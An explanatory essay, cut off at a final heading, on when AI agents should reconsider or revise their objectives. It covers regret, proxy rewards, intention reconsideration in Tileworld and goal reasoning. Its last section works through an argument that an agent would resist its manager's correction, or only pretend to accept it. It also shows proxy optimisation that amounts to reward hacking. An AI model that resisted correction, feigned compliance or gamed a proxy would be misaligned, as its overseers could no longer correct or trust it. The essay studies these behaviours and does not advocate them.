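# When and how an AI agent should reopen or revise a fixed objective during operation

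## Objectives, regret and the question of reopening a goal

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps. It takes an action, observes the result and uses it to choose the next action. The goal usually comes from outside the agent, as an instruction or as a reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes or actions so that the agent can compare them. Most theory about such agents assumes a fixed goal and studies how to reach it. A smaller body of work, spread across the philosophy of action, decision theory and machine learning, studies what an agent should do when the goal comes into doubt partway through a task.

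*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to produce a quarterly report and spends 30 actions building a table before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. At any point in those 30 actions, the agent could have carried on, asked the user, stopped and handed back what it had, or switched to fiscal quarters on its own judgement. Carrying on bases more work on a guess. Asking interrupts the user, and if the agent asks too early, the answer may be in the next file it would have opened. Stopping leaves the user without a finished report, and switching without telling the user replaces one guess with another.

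### The assigned objective, the intended objective and the proxy

In that story, what the user typed differed from what the user wanted, so the two need separate names. The assigned objective is the goal or reward function as stated. The intended objective is what the people who assigned the goal want, which the stated goal may not fully capture. The agent's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the intended objective.

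A help desk manager, the principal in this example, tells an agent to reduce the backlog of support tickets and scores it by the number of tickets it closes. The count is a proxy, but it is also the working form of the assigned objective because the manager uses it as the agent's score. She might just want a shorter queue, or she might want customers' problems solved and have picked the count because it was on her dashboard.

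*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) expresses the same distinction in symbols. The true reward function, r*, represents the designer's preferences over outcomes. It is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy reward, r̂, instead. Because the agent does not know r*, the paper treats it as a random variable. This allows an agent to hold probabilities over what its designer wants (objective uncertainty) while it optimises the proxy the designer wrote. The paper considers only rewards that depend on outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. A manager's preference about *how* tickets get closed fits this framework only if the description of the outcome includes how they were closed.

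### Four things that "changing the goal" can mean

People say that an agent "changed its goal" in at least four situations, and the case for allowing the change differs greatly among them.

The mildest kind of change is a change of plan. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani describes an agent that has to feed a family of four for a weekend. It intends to cook pasta on Saturday, so it also intends to buy the ingredients. If the shop runs out of one of them, the agent changes the menu but still feeds the family. Cariani distinguishes reconsideration, which is reopening the deliberation, from revision, which is changing the intention and adjusting the rest of the plan to fit. He lists three kinds of reason for reopening an intention: a new option, a new belief and a changed desire. Only the first two fit comfortably under planning. Someone who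 cancels a trip to a Broadway musical because the show has moved to another date has changed a plan, but someone who cancels because they no longer enjoy musicals has changed the desire behind the plan. At the help desk, an agent that stops taking the oldest ticket first and starts grouping tickets by product fault has changed its plan, and the manager may never need to know.

An agent can also correct its belief about what its principal wants when the principal's wishes have not changed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this case. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to drive to a target and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works on test maps containing grass and dirt. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered and her reward function does not penalise. If the robot took the function literally,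 it could drive straight through. The method instead has it treat the function as evidence, from a particular setting, about what Alice wants. On maps without lava, a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so the robot cannot infer from Alice's choice what she wants it to do about lava. It should treat either function as possibly what she wants and, if it is cautious, go round the lava.

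Suppose, similarly, that the help desk manager chose the number of closed tickets as the objective in a month when every closed ticket was a solved one. "Close tickets" and "solve problems" would then have required the same work, so her choice of the first wording is little evidence of what she would want in a month when they require different work.

A principal may also change what she wants. On Monday the manager wants tickets closed, but on Wednesday a large customer threatens to leave, and from then on she wants problems solved. An agent that follows her has a new assigned objective and was not wrong about the old one. This differs from correcting a mistaken belief about her objective, because it affects how the agent's earlier work should be judged. The fast closures of the first half were good work at the time if she changed her mind halfway, but not if the agent had misread her from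 the start. In practice, the two cases can be hard to tell apart. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot helping a person who is still finding out what they like. The person learns from the rewards of their own choices, while the robot sees the choices but not the rewards. The person's underlying reward function stays fixed in the model, but their behaviour shifts as they learn, so an observer could easily conclude that their preferences had changed.

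The last situation is the adoption of a different final goal, one that the agent does not derive from anything its principal wants. For example, a help-desk agent might come to value a tidy ticket database for its own sake, and close and solve fewer tickets to get it. It is hard to say by what standard the new goal is better. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a formal study of when rewards can express goals, distinguishes the setting where the agent doing the maximising also holds the preferences from the setting where a designer holds them and ranks the agent's policies from outside. In the designer's setting, changes inside the agent do not alter the standard, so a policy that sacrifices solutions for tidiness still ranks badly. When the agent holds the preferences, a change in them also changes the standard, and the new goal will tend to seem good when judged by the new preferences.

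All four changes can produce the same log of actions. An agent that slows down and starts to work carefully may have found that careful work closes more tickets in the long run. It may also have concluded that the manager wanted solutions all along, heard from her that she wants them now, or developed a preference for thoroughness that nobody asked for. An observer needs to know the reason for the behaviour to tell which change occurred. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies ideas from cybernetics to agents built on large models, argues that an agent's architecture should separate routine goal maintenance from strategic goal revision, because an agent that combines them becomes either too rigid or prone to uncontrolled drift in its objective. That seems right but incomplete. If a designer forbids all four changes, the agent cannot regroup its tickets, but if the designer permits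 them all as "adaptation", the agent may develop the unrequested preference through a series of steps that each looked like a change of plan.

### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Regret is a well-developed measure in machine learning of how badly an agent has chosen, and low regret may seem like a reason not to reopen the agent's objective. The simplest setting for regret is the multi-armed bandit, a model based on a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. In each round the agent picks one option, or arm, and sees the reward for that arm only. It can exploit, by taking the arm that looks best on present evidence, or explore, by trying an arm to learn about it. It has to do some of each. As Slivkins (2019) points out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, an algorithm that always picks the first arm never finds out whether the second is better.

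Cumulative regret is the sum, over all steps, of the benchmark's reward minus the agent's. In the basic bandit the benchmark is the arm with the highest average reward, played every time. With μ* for that average, μ(aₜ) for the average reward of the arm the agent picks at step t, and T steps in all, regret is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

Suppose the help-desk agent has two standard replies to a common complaint. Reply A solves the problem 50% of the time and reply B 70% of the time, but the agent does not know this. Over 100 customers, the benchmark of always sending B solves 70 complaints on average. Always sending A solves 50 on average, so the regret is 20. Multiplying the gap between the two success rates (0.2) by the number of times the agent picks the worse reply (100) gives the same figure more quickly, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) use this method throughout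 *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*.

Now suppose the agent tries each reply on ten customers and then stays with whichever did better. If B comes out ahead, the agent has sent A ten times and its regret is 2. If A comes out ahead by chance, the agent sends A to 90 customers and its regret is 18. With a coin toss to break ties, the agent settles on A about 18% of the time, so its expected regret is roughly 4.9. More trials would make this mistake less likely, but each extra trial of A adds 0.2 to the regret. Better algorithms adjust how long they explore based on the results so far. For two arms, Slivkins proves that one such algorithm keeps expected regret to the order of √(T log T), so regret per step approaches zero as the job gets longer.

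The definition leaves the benchmark and the reward open, so a regret figure means nothing until someone has fixed both. For problems where actions also change the situation the agent faces next, Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses as the benchmark the best policy, from some stated class, that knows the true environment. Whether or not actions have this effect, the same reward function scores the benchmark and the agent. In Slivkins's running example of a news site, the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks on a headline and 0 otherwise, so regret counts lost clicks. The model cannot represent whether the publisher should want clicks.

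### The backlog example

In a numerical version of the help-desk example, the agent has 100 steps to reduce the backlog, and at each step it can work fast or carefully. A fast step scores +1 if the manager wants closed tickets and −1 if she wants solved problems, since a customer whose ticket is closed without a fix is worse off than one who is still waiting. A careful step scores 0.6 in either case. The agent assigns probability 0.9 to the manager wanting closed tickets and 0.1 to her wanting solved problems. While it works, it sees only the count, which adds 1 for a fast step and 0.6 for a careful one.

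With those odds, fast work has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 per step, compared with 0.6 for careful work. An agent that must choose once and can't ask anyone should therefore work fast.

Suppose, though, that the manager wants solved problems. After 100 fast steps the count is 100, the highest possible, so regret by the assigned count is zero. The agent has earned −100 by the intended objective, whereas careful work throughout would have earned 60, so its regret by that objective is 60 − (−100) = 160.

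Mixed courses of action fall in between:

| Careful steps out of 100 | Regret by the assigned count | Regret by the intended objective, if the manager wants solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 160 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 158.4 |
| 20 | 8 | 128 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 |

Each careful step adds 0.4 to the agent's regret by the count and takes 1.6 off its regret by the intended objective, so every point of regret the agent saves by the count adds four points by the intended objective. Better learning therefore makes the agent do worse by the intended objective. Suppose the agent begins without knowing which kind of work scores higher on the count. A slow learner that tries careful work 20 times before it settles on fast closing does less damage than a quick one that tries it once. Over longer jobs, an algorithm of the kind Slivkins analyses would bring its regret per step by the count down towards zero,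 while its regret per step by the intended objective would rise towards 1.6.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as a case where the proxy reward for some action in some state greatly exceeds the true reward, so that a policy that is optimal for the proxy may do poorly by the true objective. For the help-desk agent, the gap is 1 − (−1) = 2 for a fast step and zero for a careful one. The gap of 2 is larger than the regret of 1.6 a step because regret compares fast closing with the best thing the agent could have done instead, which earns 0.6, not 1. The agent fits this definition without using any trick, since it does the job it was given as well as anyone could.

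So low regret by the assigned objective is no evidence that the objective is right. An agent that works fast for 100 steps will see a count of 100 whether the manager wants closed tickets or solved problems. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely under both readings leaves the odds exactly where they were, so the agent finishes with the same 0.9 it started with. More exploration would not help, because careful work also scores the same on the count under both readings. Even many reopened tickets would settle little, because the example already assumes that fast closing leaves problems unsolved, and the agent still would not know whether the manager minds. Evidence on that has to come from her, as an answer, a complaint, or some knowledge of the weeks she had in mind when she chose the count.

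## When a planning agent should reconsider, and how it revises

If the help-desk agent rethought its whole task before every ticket, it would catch some mistakes but close few tickets, because it would spend too much of its time thinking. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around this problem in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and AI researchers turned the theory into a design for planning agents.

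### Why an agent with little time should settle on plans

Before Bratman, most philosophers explained action by two kinds of mental state, beliefs and desires. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes the AI version of this view, in which a rational agent does whatever leads to the most desirable outcome, given its beliefs. Such an agent has no use for its past decisions. If it decided on Monday what to do on Friday, it calculates again on Friday. Bratman argued that an agent with limited time needs a third state, intention, which is a commitment to act that stays in force unless something reopens it. Intentions also have to meet standards that desires don't. You can rationally want to be in Paris tomorrow and also want to be in London tomorrow, but you can't rationally intend both once you know that they conflict.

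Rao and Georgeff (2013) argue in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* that intentions save thinking in two ways. Intentions give the agent its next problems to solve, and they rule out conflicting options. The agent that planned to cook pasta still has to find the ingredients, but it doesn't have to compare restaurants. Rao and Georgeff's example is a member of the US House of Representatives deciding whether to keep his seat or run for the Senate. He believes he could also retire, but he has no goal of retiring, so their model assigns retirement no payoff and he can't choose it by that calculation, however bad the Senate race looks. Leaving retirement out saves him time, but he will overlook it if it becomes his best option.

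Some philosophers hold that intentions are only combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this matters little for designing an agent, because an architecture can give intentions a separate function either way.

Cariani distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it. Suppose you have bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a musical in New York, and then one of your favourite artists announces a show near Washington at the same time. You may reconsider and still choose the musical, in which case there is nothing to revise. An agent can also be good at one task and bad at the other. If it never reconsiders, it misses the concert, but if it reconsiders readily and revises badly, it goes to the concert and still pays for the hotel room in New York.

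### A filter with an override

In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed an architecture for an agent of this kind. It became known as IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. As Cariani describes it, the agent stores its beliefs, its desires, its intentions (organised into plans) and a library of plans that it knows about. In outline, it then runs through a loop:

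1. The agent updates its beliefs with whatever it has just observed.
2. It looks for gaps in its plans and for ways to fill them. If it intends to cook pasta and has none, buying pasta becomes an option.
3. A filter compares each option with the intentions already in place and blocks the incompatible ones.
4. A filter override checks the blocked options and readmits any that look promising enough.
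5. The agent deliberates over the options that remain and adds the winner to its plans.
6. It takes its next action and starts again.

In the musical example, the filter blocks the concert because it conflicts with the trip to New York. The override may readmit the concert as an option, but the agent must still deliberate about whether to go.

The override has to take less effort to run than deliberation. If it took as much, the agent could drop the filter and always deliberate over every option. For the same reason, the arrangement is pointless in tasks where deliberation is trivial. Cariani doubts that most planning is like that, citing choosing when to change the subject of a conversation and completing a half-written script.

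A quick check will also inevitably be wrong sometimes. If the override readmitted exactly the options that deliberation would choose, the agent could act on the override alone. In practice, it will readmit some options that deliberation rejects, which wastes time, and exclude some that deliberation would have chosen, which misses opportunities. Schut and Wooldridge write in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* that an agent should ideally reopen its intentions when doing so would change them, and otherwise act. The agent can't know that in advance, so a designer has to decide which error is worse based on how fast the world changes and how long deliberation takes.

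### The rules tried in Tileworld

Most experiments on this question have used Tileworld, a simulation that Pollack and Ringuette introduced in 1990 as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office. An agent moves around a square grid and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole has a point value, obstacles block some routes, and new holes appear while the agent works. The agent intends to fill one particular hole, but may have reason to switch when a new one appears.

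As Cariani reports, Pollack and Ringuette built an IRMA agent for this world. In the more careful of its two ways of deliberating, it ranks holes by a "likely value", which divides a hole's score by the distances involved:

LV(h) = score(h) / [dist(a, h) + Σ 2·dist(h, tᵢ)]

Here a is the agent, h is the hole and the tᵢ are the tiles needed to fill it. The factor of 2 allows for a trip from the hole to each tile and back. The override is simpler and depends only on scores. It readmits a new hole if its score exceeds the current hole's by more than a threshold, v.

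A numerical example shows both kinds of error. Suppose that every hole needs one tile, that v is 5, and that the agent is heading for a 10-point hole 4 steps away, with a tile 3 steps from the hole. The likely value is 10/(4 + 6) = 1. A 6-point hole then opens 1 step from the agent, with a tile 1 step from the hole. Its likely value is 6/(1 + 2) = 2, twice that of the current hole, but it is worth fewer points, so the override does not readmit it and the agent walks past. Next, a 20-point hole opens 20 steps away, with a tile 10 steps from it. The override readmits this hole because it is worth 10 more points than the current one. The agent stops to deliberate, finds a likely value of 20/(20 + 20) = 0.5, and continues toward the 10-point hole. A low enough threshold would readmit the 6-point hole but would also cause more wasted stops like the one for the 20-point hole. With v at minus infinity,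 the agent deliberates about every option.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tried rules based on time instead. Their "cautious" agent reconsiders at every clock tick, their "bold" agent reconsiders only after finishing what it is doing, and a third agent reconsiders after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, because it wasted no time reopening decisions, while the cautious agent did best in very fast-changing worlds.

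Schut and Wooldridge ran the two extreme agents again in a simplified Tileworld, with no tiles to push and 10 points for reaching any hole. They measured the share of available points each agent collected over 15,000 time steps. With no planning time, the bold agent scored higher in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28, on a scale that ran to 80. When making a plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's score fell the most because it replanned after every move. A designer who has to fix the policy in advance therefore needs to know the rate of change and how long planning takes, but may not know either in an unfamiliar environment.

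Their alternative is an agent that decides as it goes. They took the idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated thinking as one more action with a value and a cost. At any moment the agent has a default action, which is the next step of its current plan. It can take that step or deliberate, and deliberating is worthwhile if the expected improvement in its next action exceeds the cost of the time spent. Working this out exactly could take longer than the deliberation itself, so Schut and Wooldridge use a rough estimate in Tileworld. The agent carries on if

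distance to the intended hole < average distance ÷ number of new holes,

and otherwise it deliberates. The average distance runs from the agent to every square on the grid, and the new holes are those that have appeared since it last deliberated. The right-hand side is a crude guess at how close the nearest new hole might be.

Suppose the intended hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 8. With one new hole, the right-hand side is 8, so the agent carries on. With two, it is 4, so the agent reopens its decision. As the agent gets closer to its target, it takes more new holes to make it reconsider. At 2 steps away, with the average distance still 8, it takes four.

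The agent estimates the number of holes from the rate at which they appear, which its designers give it, rather than counting them. It can therefore mistakenly stop to deliberate when nothing has changed, or walk on when a hole has just opened beside it. Even so, when planning took no time, it beat both fixed policies at every rate of change tested. As planning took longer, its score fell close to the bold agent's, although it made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge count the saved moves as an advantage, but if there is no benefit to making fewer moves, the result is closer to a draw.

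The adaptive agent reopened its plans more readily when planning took longer, which seems odd. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more happens in the world while the agent is planning, so it benefits from replanning sooner. That may be part of the reason, but the Tileworld rule also omits the penalty for thinking time that their general theory subtracts. The rule therefore can't make the agent more reluctant to stop and think when doing so takes longer.

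### Cariani's objections and his own rule

Cariani objects to the points threshold because it is tied to one version of one game. The rule fails if the aim changes from scoring as much as possible to reaching a fixed total as early as possible. Suppose an agent needs 100 points, has 97 and is walking towards a distant 10-point hole when a 3-point hole appears beside it. It should switch to the nearer hole, but under a rule that compares scores it would keep walking. Time-based rules are more general, but they depend on how long ago the agent made its plan, which matters less than what has changed since.

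An obvious repair is to replace points with desirability, meaning how much the agent wants an option all things considered, and to reopen the decision when a blocked option is more desirable than the current one by some margin. Cariani raises a small problem and a large one. The small problem is that a gap of 5 in desirability has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale, just as "5 degrees warmer" has no definite meaning until you know whether the degrees are Celsius or Fahrenheit. A designer can solve this by setting the margin for a particular scale. The large problem is that to find out how desirable an option is overall, the agent has to weigh everything that bears on it, which is what deliberation does. The override would therefore take nearly as much work as the deliberation it is meant to avoid.

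Cariani also criticises the approach that treats reconsideration as reasoning about reasoning. His target is a fuller paper by Schut and colleagues that uses the distance rule described above. He doubts that the rule's two quantities, average distance and the number of new holes, are good estimates of what they stand for, and he asks why it leaves out the value of those holes and how close they are. (In Schut and Wooldridge's runs every hole was worth the same, so leaving out value did no harm there, but it would in the original game.) His deeper complaint is that the agent is running a quick test on its surroundings, which isn't reasoning about its own reasoning in any interesting sense. The test decides whether the agent thinks further, but so does every other rule for reconsideration, so the label explains little. He finds a better starting point in Bratman's remark that people mostly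 reconsider, or don't, out of habit, and that a particular case is rational if the habit behind it is reasonable to have.

Cariani's own rule breaks desirability into the features that determine it, such as a hole's points, its distance from the agent and the distance to the nearest tile. He calls a feature a known determinant if the agent can read it off at little or no cost. The override readmits an option when at least one known determinant, dᵢ, is better than the current intention's by more than that determinant's own threshold:

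dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

In the Tileworld example, suppose that the threshold for points stays at 5 and each distance has a threshold of 2 steps. The 6-point hole beside the agent is 3 steps closer than the current one, so the override now readmits it, and the agent chooses it after deliberating. The override still readmits the distant 20-point hole because of its points, and the agent still wastes time deliberating about it. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only determinant.

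The rule takes little computation and applies generally, but it misses options that are somewhat better in every way. Suppose a 15-point hole is 2 steps from the agent, with a tile 1 step from the hole. Compared with the current hole, it is worth 5 more points, is 2 steps closer to the agent, and is 2 steps closer to its tile. None of these gains exceeds its threshold, so the override excludes the new hole, although its likely value is 15/(2 + 2) = 3.75, compared with 1 for the current hole. Lower thresholds would admit it along with many other options, and Cariani offers no method for setting them.

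A further weakness is that features the agent can't easily assess never trigger the override. Cariani considers this correct, since otherwise the agent would have to work out complicated matters just to decide whether to think. That seems fine for holes in a grid, but at the help desk the agent would react to the number of open tickets, which is easy to read, and ignore a customer's satisfaction, which is harder to assess.

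Cariani handles the agent that needs a fixed total by making progress towards that total a separate determinant. This works, but somebody has to see in advance which features will matter, and he criticized the earlier rules for depending on knowledge of the task. The account has good arguments behind it, but he says it still needs testing against its rivals in simulation, while the cruder distance rule already has experimental results.

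### What an agent can do with a goal it has reopened

An IRMA agent that reopens a decision picks an option and continues. Research on goal reasoning, which studies agents that deliberate about their own goals, gives the agent more options. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) considers such agents useful when the human operator cannot always be reached and nobody can list in advance the right goal for every situation. An agent with such a list would only need to look up its goal.

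The literature describes a family of operations on goals, which the help desk can illustrate:

| Operation | What the agent does | At the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Formulate | Creates a new goal | Forty tickets share one login fault, so the agent adds the goal of getting the fault fixed |
| Select | Chooses which waiting goal to pursue now | It works on the login fault before the billing questions |
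| Change | Replaces a goal with a similar one it can achieve | It can't restore a customer's lost file, so it aims to recover last week's copy |
| Suspend | Sets a goal aside to resume later | It leaves the billing questions until the billing system is running again |
| Delegate | Gives a goal to someone else | It passes a legal complaint to the manager |
| Abandon | Drops a goal | It gives up on a ticket because the customer has left |

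Each of these is a decision the agent can record and explain, unlike goal drift, in which the agent's behaviour moves away from its goal without any such decision.

In Aha's fullest model, an agent that runs into trouble can continue anyway, repair its plan, look for another plan to reach the same goal, or defer, reformulate or drop the goal. Changing the goal is one of the more drastic options, and an agent that tried it first would abandon goals it could have reached with a better plan.

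A simpler algorithm, goal-driven autonomy, reacts to anomalies. The planner produces a plan together with a prediction of what the agent should observe after each step, and the agent then monitors the plan in four stages:

1. **Detect a discrepancy.** The agent compares what it observes with what the plan predicted.
2. **Explain it.** It looks for a cause that would account for the difference.
3. **Formulate a goal.** If the explanation calls for one, it creates a new goal.
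4. **Manage the goals.** It adds the new goal to those that are waiting and chooses which to pursue next.

Aha's group put a version of this on a small unmanned submarine, which had to travel to a starting point, survey an area of seabed and return. During the survey, the researchers simulated an unexpected surface vessel that made engine noise and, in some trials, sent out sonar pings, which meant it was hunting for the submarine. When the agent detected only noise, it registered a discrepancy and explained it as a nearby vessel, but formed no new goal and kept surveying. When it detected pings, it concluded that the vessel was hostile, formed the goal of retreating to a safe point, and prioritized that over the survey. When the pings stopped, it resumed and finished the survey. The submarine responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in the water, three of which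 included a hostile vessel.

These results show that the four stages work together on a real vehicle with little computing power. They are much weaker evidence that an agent can work out its own new goal, because the researchers had decided beforehand that retreat was the right response to pings, and a simple set of rules turned the explanation into that goal. The water was also calm and the threat was simulated.

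A related agent faced a harder test in simulated air combat, where it controlled a team of four aircraft. It could change its goal when a prediction failed, when an enemy was outflanking it or when a better target appeared. For some of these problems, it first looked for a new plan to reach its existing goal and formed a new goal only if it found none. In 200 trials against an agent that former fighter pilots had helped to design, it won 165 and lost 5. Against a copy with simpler main components, it won 127 and lost 50. The second comparison is more informative because the two sides otherwise had the same design. But the simpler copy was worse at several things, including spotting problems, so the margin doesn't show how much of the advantage came from changing goals.

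In its basic form, goal-driven autonomy reacts when a prediction fails, so it can miss a new opportunity that breaks no prediction. IRMA's override looks for better options, and it may miss that a plan is going wrong if it finds no attractive alternative. The air-combat agent monitored for both failed predictions and better options, which seems sensible for any agent that has the time.

### Keeping the remaining intentions consistent

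Once an agent has changed one intention, it has to check the others. In van Zee and colleagues' formal account, the agent keeps a database of beliefs and intended actions, with at most one action scheduled for any moment. The database is coherent if the agent's beliefs allow for all the intended actions to be carried out together. The agent doesn't have to believe that the conditions for each action already hold. A robot can intend to cook dinner tonight without yet knowing whether it will find the ingredients, but it must drop that intention if it comes to believe it won't find them.

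The account also separates beliefs that hold whatever the agent does (strong beliefs) from those that depend on its carrying out its intentions (weak beliefs). A puzzle from the AI researcher Drew McDermott shows why this distinction is needed. Nell is tied to a railway track and a train is coming. Dudley forms a plan to rescue her. Because he expects the plan to succeed, he believes the train won't hit her, so he sees no need for the plan and deletes it. The danger then returns, and he starts planning again. If Dudley treats his belief that Nell will be safe as dependent on his plan, he won't take it as a reason to drop the plan.

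When the agent receives a new intention, van Zee and colleagues require five things of the revised list:

- The result must be coherent.
- The new intention goes in if it is possible at all, even at the expense of every old one.
- If the new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all.
- Nothing gets in except the old intentions and the new one.
- The agent drops no more than it has to.

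In one example, a household robot named Bobby intends to buy food now and cook it at the next step. It then receives the intention to buy cleaning equipment at that next step, but it has enough money for only one purchase. Bobby must drop the intention to cook because cooking falls at the same time as the new purchase, and the intention to buy food because it can't afford both purchases. It ends up intending only to buy the equipment.

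It also matters whether the agent handles several changes together or one at a time, because revising as soon as each change arrives can make it drop intentions it could have kept. Suppose it intends to go to the dentist and then eat. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and it also forms an intention to see a film at the time it had set aside for eating. If it considers both changes at once, it keeps the dentist and adds the film. If it deals with the news about eating first, it has to drop either the dentist or the meal, and the rules don't favour either. If it keeps the meal, the film then replaces the meal, and the agent has cancelled the dentist unnecessarily.

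A coherent set of intentions isn't necessarily sensible. In another example from van Zee and colleagues, Bobby intends to buy food now and equipment two steps later, and the only way to afford both is to rob a bank in between. The rules allow the new intention, and Bobby's database then implies that it will commit the robbery. They suggest recording as a strong belief that Bobby will never rob a bank or, more reliably, removing robbery from its available actions. Both remedies require someone to anticipate the robbery.

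These revision rules assume that something else has already decided that the new intention is worth adopting, so the requirement that it take precedence is also less strange than it looks. They don't specify when an agent should reconsider.

In running systems, the remaining difficulty is often an outdated assumption several layers down. In *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, Wray and Laird (2011) studied agents that break a task into subtasks, and those into further subtasks. One of them, a simulated fighter pilot with more than 450 subtasks, counts the aircraft in the area and chooses a defensive attack if the enemy has more. If an enemy plane then leaves and the sides are equal, the agent should switch to an offensive attack, but it has stored its count as a settled assumption and keeps fighting defensively, perhaps while its partners expect it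 to switch. A programmer could write a rule for each such case, but would have to foresee every way in which a change at one level can undermine an assumption at another. Wray and Laird prefer to build the check into the architecture. The basic mechanism records which facts each subtask depends on, and when one of those facts stops being true, the agent removes the subtask and everything it concluded there.

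### What stays fixed throughout

In nearly all of this work, the agent changes its goals but not the standard for judging them. Tileworld agents switch holes to score more points. The air-combat agent changes its goals to win, and the submarine retreats because its designers ranked retreat above surveying. Van Zee and colleagues take each new intention as given. Cariani's model allows an agent's desires to change from moment to moment, but the override compares options by the agent's current desires and can't determine whether those desires are wrong.

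A help-desk agent with all this machinery would handle tickets well. It would notice that forty of them share a fault, put billing questions on hold during an outage, and keep its plans in order. It would also go on closing tickets fast. Under its plan, each fast step should add 1 to the count, and each one does, so the agent finds no discrepancy. No other way of working adds more to the count, so the override has nothing to readmit. The agent also isn't likely to consider asking the manager what she wants. In Cariani's formal version, an option reaches deliberation only if it helps bring about the conditions for something the agent already intends, or if it is a better answer to a question the plan has already answered. The agent's plan covers which ticket to take next, but not whether the manager wants tickets closed or problems solved.

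## Reasons to keep an objective fixed, and how revision differs from drift

The planning agents described so far can replace almost any goal except the standard they use to compare goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent would also defend that standard against change. He counts goal preservation among the "drives", tendencies he expects in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

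### The goal-preservation argument

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, puts the case in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. An agent compares possible futures by the goal it has now.
2. If its goal changed, it would later work towards the new goal, and would usually achieve less of the present one.
3. By its present goal, then, a future in which the goal changes is usually worse than one in which it stays the same.
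4. If the agent can foresee the change and prevent it cheaply enough, it has reason to do so.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The same reasoning applies to the help-desk agent. Suppose that its goal really is the count of closed tickets, that it has 100 steps left, and that the manager is about to reset it to work carefully. It will add 100 to the count if left alone, but only 60 if reset. The reset would lower the final count by 40, so the agent has reason to prevent it by any means that would lower the count by less than that. The manager may be making the change because customers are leaving, but the count doesn't include lost customers.

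Under this argument, an agent still has reason to examine its goal closely, but not to replace it. Omohundro points out that an agent that can modify itself will expect its later versions to do the same, and their changes will serve its present goal only if the agent has made that goal clear.

Omohundro gives three exceptions to step 2, all of which he considers odd. A goal might refer to itself, as when an agent wants its stored goal to have the value zero. Storing the goal might take so much memory that the agent would gain by deleting parts it never expects to use. An agent might also adopt a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals so that they believe its threats. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds agents under duress, such as a defeated military system that accepts new goals to avoid destruction. At the help desk, suppose the manager will shut the agent down if she catches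 it resisting the reset. Resistance is then worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the agent should accept the reset, worth 60, whenever its chance of success is below 60%. It would do even better by only pretending to accept, so this kind of compliance is a poor basis for trust.

Step 1 needs more support than it usually gets. Omohundro defends it by arguing that an agent without consistent preferences wastes resources. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, you will drive in circles and never be better off. This argument supports only consistency at any one time. Someone who prefers Memphis this year and Chicago next year has no circular preference in either year. They will pay for the same move repeatedly if their preferences keep switching back, but not if their preferences change once and stay changed.

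In practice, it matters more whether the stated goal is the agent's ultimate goal. Suppose the help-desk agent's goal is to give the manager what she wants, and it treats her instructions as evidence of what that is. When she tells it to work carefully, it becomes almost certain that she wants solved problems. Following the correction then gains about 1.6 per step, measured by the goal it already had, and the same four steps now give it reason to allow the correction. Its goal stays fixed, and it would have reason to resist attempts to make it stop caring what she wants. Such uncertainty gives an agent reason to defer only under certain conditions, but the example shows that goal preservation isn't always an obstacle to correction.

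### Why a principal wants stability

The manager has her own reasons for wanting the objective to stay the same. She has to plan around the agent. If she staffed the phone line expecting the agent to close 100 tickets, and it switches to careful work without telling her, she will be 40 tickets short. She also has to answer for the results. If customers complain about rushed replies and the agent rushed because she told it to, she knows what to correct. But if the agent picked its own objective along the way, she first has to find out which objective produced which replies.

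A fixed objective also protects the manager against manipulation. If a help-desk agent changes its objective whenever it meets a good enough argument, anyone who writes to it and argues well can gain some control over it. For example, a customer who wants a refund has an incentive to argue that the manager would really want to give one.

None of this gives the agent a reason to resist the manager herself. Goal preservation favours blocking every change, including hers, whereas she wants the agent to block only the changes she didn't authorise. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent prone to drift can be pushed into harmful actions, but one that never drifts may be hard to correct and, if it were deceptive, could pursue its deception for longer.

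### Does an advanced agent need a fixed goal?

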